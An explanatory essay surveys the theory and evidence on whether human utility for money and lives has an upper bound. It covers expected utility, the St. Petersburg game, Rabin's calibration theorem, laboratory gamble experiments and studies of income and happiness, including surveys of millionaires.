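# Is Human Utility for Money and Lives Bounded? The Empirical Evidence and What Preference Learners Can Infer from It

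## What does it mean for a person's utility to be bounded?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe and assess choices, especially when the results are uncertain. A person's utility is bounded above if it never exceeds some fixed number, no matter how much money the person has, how many lives they save, or how good the outcome is in other ways. Whether people's utility has such a ceiling is partly a factual question, and happiness surveys, choices between gambles, and donations to save lives all provide relevant evidence. But they are relevant in different ways, because "utility" has several meanings and a curve can flatten without having a ceiling.

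### Expected utility

Before Daniel Bernoulli, mathematicians priced a gamble at its expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a translation of his 1738 Latin paper, Bernoulli (1954) imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is ten thousand ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If so, a gamble's worth depends on who holds it as well as on the prizes and the odds.

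Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. In symbols, du = b·dx/x, where x is wealth and b is a constant. Adding up these small steps gives a logarithm, u(x) = b·log(x/a), where a is the person's starting wealth. Doubling wealth then adds the same utility for a beggar as for a banker. Bernoulli allowed exceptions, such as a prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom.

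One of his examples applies this rule to a player who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 of them on a fair coin. The player ends with either 50 or 150 ducats, an average of 100, which is what he would have if he didn't play. But his average utility is ½·log 50 + ½·log 150, which equals the logarithm of about 86.6. Playing is therefore as good as having 86.6 ducats for certain (the certainty equivalent of the gamble), and so as bad as losing more than 13 ducats. If he had owned 200 ducats, the same bet would have been as bad as losing only about 6.

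The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability: EU = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ). Expected utility theory holds that people prefer, or ought to prefer, the gamble with the highest expected utility.

Bernoulli assumed that people should average utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from conditions on preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out as four axioms. The first is that the person can compare any two gambles, and the second is that these comparisons never run in a circle. The third is that if one gamble lies between two others in preference, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. The fourth is that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the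 preference between them. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Their choices determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

This makes utility measurable. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives an example in which $500 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1. A person who finds $600 for sure exactly as good as a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $500 must give $600 a utility of 0.6. If the same person is indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 20% chance of $10,000 with an 80% chance of $500, then $10,000 has a utility of 5. An experimenter can measure the utility of larger amounts in the same way, up to the largest prize available. In the 1949 experiment whose history Moscati tells, with ten Harvard undergraduates and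 five National Guardsmen, the prizes went up to $5.07.

Suppose a person's utility is 0 for $500 and 1 for $1,000, and never exceeds 10. Then the person would never prefer a one-in-ten chance of a prize, with $500 otherwise, to a sure $1,000, however large the prize. If the person's utility had no ceiling, a large enough prize would make the gamble better, even if the chance of winning were one in a billion.

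A person's ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether their utility is bounded. That takes choices between gambles, or some other measure of how far apart the outcomes are in utility. An umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows that utilities with the same ranking can favor different choices. The chance of rain is 60%. If walking dry without an umbrella has utility 10, walking dry with one has 5 and getting wet has 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Similarly, the function x/(1+x) never rises above 1, yet it ranks sums of money exactly as x does, so the fact that someone always prefers more money to less is no evidence about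 whether their utility is bounded.

### Four curves that are easy to confuse

The table gives four utility functions for wealth, with x in thousands of dollars. Units of utility are arbitrary, so utilities in different rows are not comparable. The last column is based on a choice between having $100,000 for sure and flipping a fair coin that leaves the person with $1,000 on tails and some larger sum on heads. It shows how large that sum must be for the coin flip to be as good as the certain $100,000.

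| Utility function | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | Ceiling | Sum needed on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, √x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none | $361,000 |
| Logarithm, log₁₀ x | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | none | $10 million |
| x/(1+x) | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 1, never reached | no sum is enough |
| x up to 100, then flat | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100, reached at $100,000 | no sum is enough |

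A square-root utility function is concave, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. This is called diminishing marginal utility. The function is still unbounded, because enough wealth raises utility above any given number. Doubling utility takes four times the wealth.

The logarithm also rises without limit, but slowly, by one unit for each tenfold increase in wealth. To reach a utility of 20, a person would need 10²⁰ thousand dollars, far more money than exists. So the logarithm is unbounded only because of sums nobody will ever hold, and over the fortunes people do hold, it can look much like a bounded curve.

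With x/(1+x), more money is always better, but utility never reaches its ceiling. The first $1,000 is worth 0.5 to this person, while everything above $100,000, up to all the wealth in the world, is worth less than 0.01. The last row shows satiation, where the person has no use for money beyond $100,000. Satiation implies bounded utility, but x/(1+x) shows that utility can be bounded without satiation.

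Diminishing marginal utility is thus a much weaker claim than a ceiling. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) makes this point about concave functions in general. Even marginal utility that falls to zero does not guarantee a ceiling. Marginal utility is 1/(2√x) for the square root, a constant times 1/x for the logarithm, and 1/(1+x)² for x/(1+x). All three go to zero, but only the last function is bounded. Utility has a ceiling only if marginal utility falls fast enough for the sum of all further gains to be finite, and a fall at the rate of 1/x is just too slow. Economists measure this speed by the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one per cent.

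Three of the four curves already appear in Bernoulli's paper, because he printed at its end a 1728 letter from the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer. Both men wanted to explain the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay twenty ducats to play. Cramer first tried satiation. If sums above 2²⁴ ducats (nearly 17 million) bring no further pleasure, the game is worth 13 ducats. But a hundred million surely gives more satisfaction than ten million, if not ten times as much, so he then proposed that utility grows as the square root of the sum, which makes the game worth less than 3 ducats. With Bernoulli's logarithmic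 utility, the game is worth about 4 ducats to someone who owns 100 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000.

So the refusal to pay twenty ducats, striking as it is, fits a ceiling and also fits two curves that have none. (Prizes that grow faster than Cramer's and Bernoulli's bring the infinity back for both of those curves.)

Refusals can also mislead for another reason. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and Bernoulli concluded that a man who stakes his entire fortune is a simpleton, no matter how much he might win. If someone with this utility function turned down such a gamble, an observer who saw only that they had refused an enormous prize might infer that their utility has an upper bound, when they refused only because they could be ruined.

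### Choosing, feeling and judging

So far, utility has meant the weight of an outcome in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this decision utility and distinguish it from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of living through the outcome. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

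People with normal memories show a similar gap, and Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment that bears directly on whether utility has a ceiling. Volunteers watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips, some in versions of about 45 seconds and others in versions of about 120, and moved a knob to report how they felt from moment to moment. Later they ranked the clips by how much each would contribute to the experience of watching a compilation. Length had no effect on the rankings, even though the long version of a pleasant clip had much the same content and feeling throughout and so gave well over twice as much total pleasure. An observer who inferred utility from the rankings would have concluded that a pleasant clip's utility did not increase with its duration, although the total pleasure did.

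A person's experienced utility could also be bounded while their decision utility is not. The pleasure of food normally drops to zero, or turns negative, when people eat past the point of being full, and perhaps there is a limit to how intense a pleasure the nervous system can produce. In Kahneman and colleagues' formal theory, the utility of a moment may be bounded or unbounded, and the utility of an episode is the sum over its moments. If the utility of a moment has a maximum, a lifetime's experienced utility cannot exceed that maximum times the length of the life. This limit doesn't apply to decision utility, because people care about things they will never experience. They leave money to their children, and some would die for them. A rich woman whose mood no longer changes with her wealth might still take risks to increase it.

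Utility can also mean a person's considered view of what is good, the judgement they would stand by after reflection, which may not match their choices or feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen suggested describing each person by three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for commitments that can go against both. A limit to what someone wants for themselves would show up in the first ranking but might be absent from the third.

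Even a person who chooses in full accord with their considered view can have bounded decision utility while seeing unbounded value in outcomes. Suppose someone believes that saving n people is n times as good as saving one, but chooses between risky rescues by the expected value of n/(1+n). The value they see in lives has no limit, but their decision utility stays below 1. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as "pure" risk aversion, an aversion to risk in value itself. Some would object that decision utility only summarizes choices and measures nothing in the person. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, reports no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

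### One's own money and other people's lives

People with little money spend it on what they need most. As they get more, they spend it on things they could more easily do without, which is the usual reason each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. This explanation depends on the same person receiving all the dollars, since the next dollar is worth less to someone who has already used earlier ones to pay for food and housing.

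Saving lives is different in this respect. When a rescuer pulls a second person out of the water, the benefit goes to someone the first rescue did not help, and that person has as much at stake as the first did. Utilitarians say that improving n lives by a given amount is n times as good as improving one. Beckstead and Thomas add that views that prioritize the badly off or value equality do not automatically limit the total either.

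A person's utility for lives reflects how much that person cares about saving them, and this concern may grow more slowly as the numbers rise, even though the stakes for each person in the water stay the same. A preference for certainty could also make the utility concave. In expected utility theory, someone who would rather save ten people for sure than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven has a concave utility for lives over that range, but this doesn't show whether their utility is bounded.

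Evidence about one good therefore does not carry over to the other, but the two are linked because people can give money away. Someone who would spend a fortune of any size on saving lives has a use for the billionth dollar that their own consumption could never provide. For very large sums, such a person's decision utility for money depends on how they value lives and how much it costs to save one.

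### Why a ceiling matters

If expected utility is the right guide, whether a person's utility has a ceiling affects how they should weigh small chances of enormous outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. If utility has no ceiling, some payoff is always large enough to justify giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of getting it, however tiny the chance. If utility has a ceiling, the person may eventually turn down any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call the first attitude reckless and the second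 timid, and they find both hard to accept.

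## Can choices over finite sums show whether utility is bounded?

Every gamble that anyone has faced had a largest prize. Choices between such gambles can show the shape of a person's utility function only up to the largest prize, but whether utility has a ceiling depends entirely on how the function continues above that prize.

Suppose a person's choices among gambles with prizes up to $10,000 fit square-root utility perfectly, so that $10,000 has a utility of 100. Above $10,000, their utility for x dollars might still be √x, which has no upper bound, or it might be 200 − 10,000/√x, which never reaches 200. The second formula is also concave and has the same value and slope as the first at $10,000. Choices between gambles with prizes of $10,000 or less cannot distinguish the two, but a choice involving a larger prize can. For example, the person might be offered either $10,000 for sure or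 a fair coin flip that pays a larger prize on heads and nothing on tails. If their utility is √x throughout, they prefer the coin flip once the prize exceeds $40,000. If their utility is bounded by 200, they take the sure $10,000 however large the prize is.

The same problem arises at higher stakes, though. Someone who flips the coin for $50,000 does not have a ceiling of 200, but they could have one of 300. Assuming that marginal utility never rises doesn't help much either. As long as the last dollar in the observed range adds something, utility could continue from there in a straight line, without a ceiling. So choices over a finite range can never rule out a ceiling, and they can rule out unbounded utility only if they show satiation and marginal utility never rises again.

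This is an identification problem because bounded and unbounded utility functions can fit the same choices equally well. Researchers who infer a ceiling from choices either fit an equation that already has one, or find that the curve looks almost flat near the top of the tested range and assume it stays that way at higher amounts.

### What a person with or without a ceiling would have to choose

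One way around the problem is to ask what a person with each kind of utility function would have to choose. Cox and Sadiraj's *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small* (2008) proves one result for unbounded utility and one for bounded utility, and they find both uncomfortable.

If a person's utility for money is unbounded, there is a St. Petersburg gamble that they would prefer to any sure sum. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize for a first head on toss k is large enough to have a utility of at least 2ᵏ. The chance of winning that prize is 1/2ᵏ, so each possible toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. For logarithmic utility, prizes of e raised to the power 2ᵏ are large enough, and the first five are about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. This gamble pays less than $3,000 seven times out of eight, but someone with logarithmic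 utility would still choose it over any sure sum.

Nobody could honour such an offer, but Cox and Sadiraj point out that shortened versions are affordable and can test a fitted curve. For square-root utility, they suggest a game that pays $1, $4, $16 or $64 if the first head comes on toss one, two, three or four, and $256 otherwise. Its expected value is $23.50. The expected square root of the payoff is 3, so someone with square-root utility values the game at $9 and would rather have $10 for sure. If people turn down the $10 to play the game, their utility for these sums is not a square root, but it could still be either bounded or unbounded.

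Now suppose that utility has a ceiling M, which it approaches but never reaches. A coin flip between a small sum x and a prize G has expected utility (u(x) + u(G))/2. However large G is, this stays below (u(x) + M)/2. That number lies between u(x) and the ceiling, so if utility rises continuously there is some sum z for which

u(z) = (u(x) + M)/2.

Someone whose utility has a ceiling prefers z for sure to a coin flip between x and any prize, where z is the sum whose utility is halfway between u(x) and the ceiling. If the utility function is x/(1+x), with x in thousands of dollars, the halfway point from nothing is $1,000. Someone with this function would take $1,000 over a coin flip between nothing and all the money in the world.

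Cox and Sadiraj call this implausible risk aversion. Its implausibility depends on the size of z, and the proof guarantees only that z is finite. The function x/(c+x) is bounded for every positive c, and it reaches half its upper limit at x = c. If c is $10 billion, a person starting with nothing prefers $10 billion for sure to an even chance of any larger amount, and plenty of people would share that preference. The result is therefore a strong argument against utility that levels off at small sums, but hardly any argument against utility that levels off only at very large ones.

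### Seventy-seven dollars or an unlimited prize

The ceilings that come out of laboratory data can be very low. A popular equation for fitting risky choices is the expo-power function,

u(y) = (1/α)·(1 − e^(−α·y^(1−r))).

When α is positive and r is below 1, the exponential term shrinks towards zero as y grows, so utility approaches a ceiling of 1/α. Cox and Sadiraj's main example has α = 0.029 and r = 0.269, the values that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury estimated from lottery choices in a laboratory. The ceiling is then 1/0.029, or about 34.5. The utility of nothing is 0, so the halfway point is the sum z at which the exponential term equals one half:

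- 0.029·z^0.731 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693
- z^0.731 ≈ 23.9
- z ≈ 23.9^(1/0.731) ≈ 76.9

Someone with this utility function would rather have $77 for sure than flip a coin between nothing and an unlimited prize. For them, $1,000 has about 99% of the utility of the unlimited prize.

A person who needed $77 tonight to avoid eviction might keep it rather than take an even chance of a million dollars, but it is hard to imagine anyone else doing so. The fitted curve is therefore probably wrong about large prizes. This doesn't show that people's utility is unbounded, because a bounded curve with a much higher ceiling would also predict that they take the coin flip.

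Whether a fitted utility curve has a ceiling can depend on the equation used. Cox and Sadiraj compare two curves fitted to the same choices from a 2005 experiment by Holt and Laury. One is a power function with r = 0.76, so utility is proportional to y^0.24 and has no ceiling. The other is an expo-power function with r = 0.4 and α = 0.07, which does have a ceiling. On the bounded curve, $46 for sure is better than a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large. On the unbounded curve, the coin flip is better once the prize exceeds about $830. Yet the unbounded curve implies more caution over small sums, since it values a coin flip between $77 and nothing at only $4.30, compared with $15.80 on the bounded curve.

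The same equation gives different answers with different data. When fitted to two other sets of laboratory choices, the expo-power function has a negative α (−1.06 and −1.10), which makes it rise without limit. With α = −1.06 and r = 0.82, marginal utility increases once the amount exceeds roughly £3,300, so a person who is cautious with £30 would seek risk with sums above that. This seems no more believable than the $77.

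People also choose inconsistently, so estimates have to allow for noise. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that standard models of noisy choice can go wrong even when the stakes change very little. In their example, an analyst fits power functions to Anne's and Bob's choices and finds Anne more risk-averse. Given $8 for sure or a coin flip between $4 and $12, Anne takes the sure sum 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts are tripled, the fitted models predict 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, which makes Bob look more risk-averse. If the predicted order can reverse between $8 and $24, a fitted curve is a poor guide to what the same people would do with millions.

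### Weighting the probabilities

Cox and Sadiraj's two results also hold for rank-dependent utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, so switching from expected utility theory to either one does not avoid the problem. In both theories, people replace probabilities with decision weights, typically giving too much weight to small chances of large gains.

For a bounded function, the derivation changes only in the weight given to an even chance of the better outcome. If that weight is g instead of one half, the critical sum z solves u(z) = g·M + (1−g)·u(x). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated g at 0.42. With that weight and the same expo-power curve, the critical sum, which is preferred to a coin flip for any prize, drops from $77 to about $55.

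Probability weighting can make an unbounded function more prone to infinite values. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, the value of a gain grows as roughly its 0.88th power, while the weight of a tiny probability shrinks only as about its 0.62th power. In the original St. Petersburg game, each further toss therefore eventually adds about a fifth more value than the one before, so the game is worth more than any sure sum even without specially enlarged prizes. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, found that a gamble can have infinite value in this theory even when its expected payout is finite, which cannot happen in expected utility theory with a concave function.

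### From small bets to a very low ceiling

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem showing that everyday caution about small, slightly favourable bets can imply absurd conclusions about large sums. Suppose someone has a concave utility function for total wealth and would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich they were. Then their utility has a very low upper bound.

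Cox and Sadiraj (2006) give a short derivation in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*. If someone turns down the bet at wealth w, gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. Because marginal utility never rises with wealth, each dollar gained adds at least u′(w+110), and each dollar lost takes away at most u′(w−100). Hence 110·u′(w+110) ≤ 100·u′(w−100). These wealth levels are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh with every $210.

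If the marginal utility of a dollar at the person's present wealth is 1, the next $210 adds at most 210 units of utility, and each further $210 adds at most 10/11 as much as the $210 before it. These gains sum to at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 units, however much the person wins. Losing $210 reduces utility by at least 210 units, and each further $210 lost reduces it by at least a tenth more than the last, so losing $1,680 (eight steps) reduces it by at least 2,400 units. The person must therefore turn down any coin flip that could lose them $1,680, no matter how large the prize.

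The conclusion covers every possible prize only because the premise covers every level of wealth. Rabin also gave versions with a limited premise. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) quotes one in which someone turns down the $100/$110 bet at any wealth up to $300,000. When they own $290,000, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $2,000 and gaining $12 million. This choice is absurd, but it does not imply a ceiling, because their utility above $300,000 is limited only by its slope at that point.

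Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2012) use an even narrower premise in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* They imagine 115 choices, each between a sure sum and a coin flip that pays $100 less or $110 more than that sum. The sure sums run from $125 to $24,065. Someone with concave utility who takes the sure sum every time must prefer $3,000 for sure to a coin flip between $125 and $3.2 million.

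The far more natural conclusion is that people refuse small bets for some reason other than the curvature of their utility for wealth, though one could instead conclude that their utility has a very low ceiling. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) describes two explanations from the literature. People may be averse to even very small risks, for instance because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Or they may judge each bet on its own, without combining it with their wealth and the other risks they face. The paper notes that the first explanation may fail unless people also ignore their other risks.

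Cox and Sadiraj similarly point out that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to be assigned to total wealth. If people instead assign it to gains and losses, then refusing the bet at every level of wealth is the same choice repeated, and it doesn't show how utility changes for larger gains. Their example is a utility function that grows as the 0.9th power of gains above a dollar, so it is unbounded. Someone with this utility function refuses to risk $100 for $110 at any level of wealth, but will risk $1,680 for $3,412.

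### Do people meet Rabin's premise?

Rabin presented his premise as obviously realistic but did not test it experimentally. In a later study that Cox and Sadiraj discuss, only 10% of a group of MBA students would play the $100/$110 bet for real money. But each student made one choice at one level of wealth, and the theorem applies only if the same person would refuse at many levels. Cox and Sadiraj show that the students who refused could each have a different utility function that leads them to refuse this bet but still implies reasonable choices about large sums.

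A proper test has to vary the same person's wealth. In an experiment in Calcutta, students chose between x rupees for sure and a coin flip between x − 20 and x + 30, with x ranging from 100 to 6,000. The two outcomes of the flip differed by 50 rupees, about a day's pay. Choosing the sure amount four times in a row was enough to imply absurd caution about large sums. Cox and Sadiraj report an estimate that about half the students chose this way, with a 90% confidence interval from 29% to 70%.

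Harrison and colleagues ran a larger test with 590 students at Georgia State University, who each made 28 such choices in a session of 100. The safe option paid between $15 and $135, which the researchers treated as wealth the student had acquired in the laboratory. The risky option always had a slightly higher expected value. The same bet appeared with different safe sums. For example, an even chance of losing $8 or gaining $10 came up once with $15 and once with $135. A computer shuffled the order, and dice picked one of the 100 choices for payment.

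The estimated probability that a student chose the safe option fell from 68% with $15 of laboratory money to 33% with $135, crossing 50% at around $60. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise is false for these students, because they were cautious only when they had little laboratory money.

The Calcutta result is about individuals and the Georgia result is about an average, so they conflict less than they seem to. A third of the choices at $135 were still safe, and some students may have been cautious throughout. The size of the Georgia students' change is also puzzling, because the test assumes that they added the laboratory money to everything else they owned. A student who did that would hardly change their mind about an $8 loss because they were $120 richer. Many of them probably compared the loss with the $15 or $135 in front of them. If so, the experiment casts doubt on the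 idea that people assign utility to their total wealth, as well as on Rabin's premise. Either way, refusing a small bet is weak evidence of a ceiling on utility for large fortunes.

### St. Petersburg games for real money

People's unwillingness to pay much for the St. Petersburg game is the oldest argument for bounded utility, but most of the evidence comes from hypothetical offers. People may also reasonably doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes. If the bank can pay no more than 2²⁵ dollars (about $34 million), a game that starts at $2 and doubles has an expected value of $26, so someone who cared only about average winnings would bid no more than that.

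Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, removed this doubt by limiting the number of tosses. In 2007 they offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine bets, with a maximum of one to nine tosses. A bet paid 2ⁿ euros if the first head came on toss n, so the top prize was 512 euros, and it paid nothing if every toss was tails. A bet with a maximum of N tosses has an expected value of N euros, and they offered it for 25 cents less than that. Participants used their own money, and one of their nine decisions was picked at random and carried out.

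Anyone who maximized expected winnings would have bought all nine bets. The participants turned down 127 of 270 offers, or 47%, and 26 of the 30 people refused at least once. While 87% bought the one-toss bet, only 17% bought the nine-toss bet. So most people don't value even modest gambles at their expected winnings, and like them less as the payoffs become more spread out.

These refusals depend only on utility up to the person's wealth plus about 500 euros and, like refusals of the original game, they also fit utility curves without a ceiling. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and a total wealth of 1,000 euros would refuse the nine-toss bet at 8.75 euros, but would buy it if their wealth were 5,000 euros. People may also refuse even if their utility isn't curved. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) finds support for an old conjecture that people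 neglect events with small probabilities. A person who ignored every outcome with a probability below 1% would count only the first six tosses and value the unlimited game at 6 euros, even if every extra euro mattered equally to them. Low bids can also arise without human preferences. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports low bids from most of 28 language models, which then bid the exact expected value once the game was limited to 20 tosses.

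Cox, Kroll and colleagues (2018), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, reversed the game so that players faced losses. Fifteen students could accept N euros on condition that they pay back 2ⁿ euros if the first head came on toss n, with at most N tosses. Playing was worth zero on average. Refusals again rose with the number of tosses, closely following the pattern for winnings. The most that anyone could gain was nine euros, so a limit on how much people value large fortunes cannot explain the refusals. Ordinary risk aversion could, so the researchers ran a second experiment with waiting time in place of money losses. One group preferred to gamble over waiting times, and ignoring small probabilities would have made the game look even better. A separate group nevertheless refused St. Petersburg games over waiting time in much the same way.

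## Does reported happiness stop rising with income?

Choices between gambles depend on people's attitudes to risk and small probabilities as well as their desire for money. Happiness surveys provide evidence about experienced utility without involving risk. Researchers ask people with different incomes how they feel, or how satisfied they are with their lives, and compare the answers.

For about a decade, the best-known finding in this field was that happiness rises with income until about $75,000 a year and then stops rising. If so, happiness would satiate at an income many people reach.

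### From a plateau to a straight line

The $75,000 figure comes from a Gallup survey that questioned 1,000 US residents a day. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses from 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt happy, smiled a lot, worried or been sad. They also asked people to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

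Positive feelings were 0.8 percentage points more common among people with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 than among those with $60,000 to $90,000. They were another 0.35 points more common above $120,000, but that difference was not statistically significant, even with more than 110,000 people in the top two groups. Worry and sadness levelled off too, while ladder scores rose by 0.23 from each of these income groups to the next. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness. The famous $75,000 figure is the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 band, where the rise in happiness seemed to end.

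Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1,725,994 reports, average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income and showed no plateau, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. On such a line, the difference in average happiness between households with $20,000 and $60,000 is the same as between households with $60,000 and $180,000.

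The participants chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of Americans. But Killingsworth had a good explanation for the plateau in earlier studies. Someone who answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question can't report feeling even better. In those studies, over 70% of answers from even the poorest group were the best possible, as were well over 80% of answers from people with higher incomes. On Killingsworth's continuous scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

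Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between, and found both patterns in it (*Income and emotional well-being*, 2023). They ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and compared people at the same rank across bands. At the 15th percentile, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. The line for average happiness is straight partly because the flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest cancel out.

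Killingsworth and colleagues compare the Gallup questions to a dementia test that most healthy people pass with full marks. Such a test can measure how impaired a patient is, but it cannot distinguish people of average intelligence from brilliant ones. Similarly, the Gallup questions could measure unhappiness. Kahneman and Deaton had correctly found that unhappiness stops falling at a certain income, but they mistakenly applied this finding to everyone.

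The least happy people are therefore the best evidence for satiation in these data, but their happiness levels off well below the top of the scale. Someone at the 15th percentile is near the middle and could feel much better. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. If so, these people's experienced utility for money levels off because of limits on what money can buy, and we can't infer from it how good a person can feel.

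The overall effect is also small. Median happiness is about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. If each doubling of income continued to add the same amount, another ten points would require an income of about $70 million a year. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income matters less than a third as much for daily feelings as a headache does.

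*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* reviews studies of American time-use and German panel data in which income had no relation to daily happiness. By contrast, *Economic development and emotional well-being* finds that emotional well-being rises with national income, both between countries and within a country over time. It covers 33 European countries, uses graded questions about several emotions, and suggests that weak measures may explain some of the earlier null results.

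For people's overall evaluation of their lives, the evidence against a plateau is stronger. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) tested the claim that income stops mattering once people have met their basic needs. They used ladder scores from 155 countries with over 95% of the world's population. Among countries with a GDP per head below $15,000, the average score rose by 0.25 standard deviations for each unit of log income, and among richer countries it rose by 0.67. When they compared people within the same country, the slope was steeper above a household income of $15,000 than below it in 61 of 98 countries. Neither comparison shows a levelling off, though the steeper slope between richer countries may not be caused by income, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

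### Millionaires and the Forbes list

Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's participants, about 400 people, had household incomes above $500,000, and he pooled them into one group. Researchers have had to seek out rich people to study the effects of larger fortunes.

For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985) wrote to 100 people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, each worth at least $125 million, and to 100 people picked from telephone books in the same places. Forty-nine of the rich group and 62 of the comparison group replied. The rich group said they were happy 77% of the time, against 62% for the comparison group, and rated their satisfaction with life at 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.70. But on another happiness question, 37% of the rich scored below the comparison group's average, and one man with an enormous self-made fortune could not remember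 ever being happy.

The comparison group had an average net worth of $122,000, so the people on the Forbes list had at least a thousand times as much, or ten doublings. They were about one point more satisfied, which is at most a tenth of a point per doubling. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with money, since the rich group was 20 years older on average.

*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) had much larger samples, from two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries. In the first, 2,129 people reported their satisfaction with life, and in the second, 2,026 people reported how happy they were with their lives in general.

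| Net worth, first survey | Satisfaction (1–7) | Net worth, second survey | Happiness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5–2.9 million | 5.79 | $1–1.9 million | 7.81 |
| $3–7.9 million | 5.81 | $2–4.9 million | 7.87 |
| $8–14.9 million | 5.97 | $5–9.9 million | 7.72 |
| $15 million or more | 5.84 | $10 million or more | 8.03 |

After adjusting for age, country and other differences, Donnelly and colleagues found that only people with more than about $8 million in the first survey, and more than $10 million in the second, were happier than the poorest millionaires. The differences were small, and the first survey's result for the top group was only marginal. They read this as a sign that happiness never quite stops rising with wealth. It could also be a slow, steady rise that the surveys were too noisy to detect at every step.

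Either way, the rise is slow. At a tenth of a point per doubling, people with $15 million or more should be roughly 0.3 points more satisfied than people with about $2 million. The difference in the table is 0.05, or about 0.1 after the adjustments. The top group has only 246 people, so chance might explain part of the shortfall, but a flattening curve fits the figures at least as well as a straight line does.

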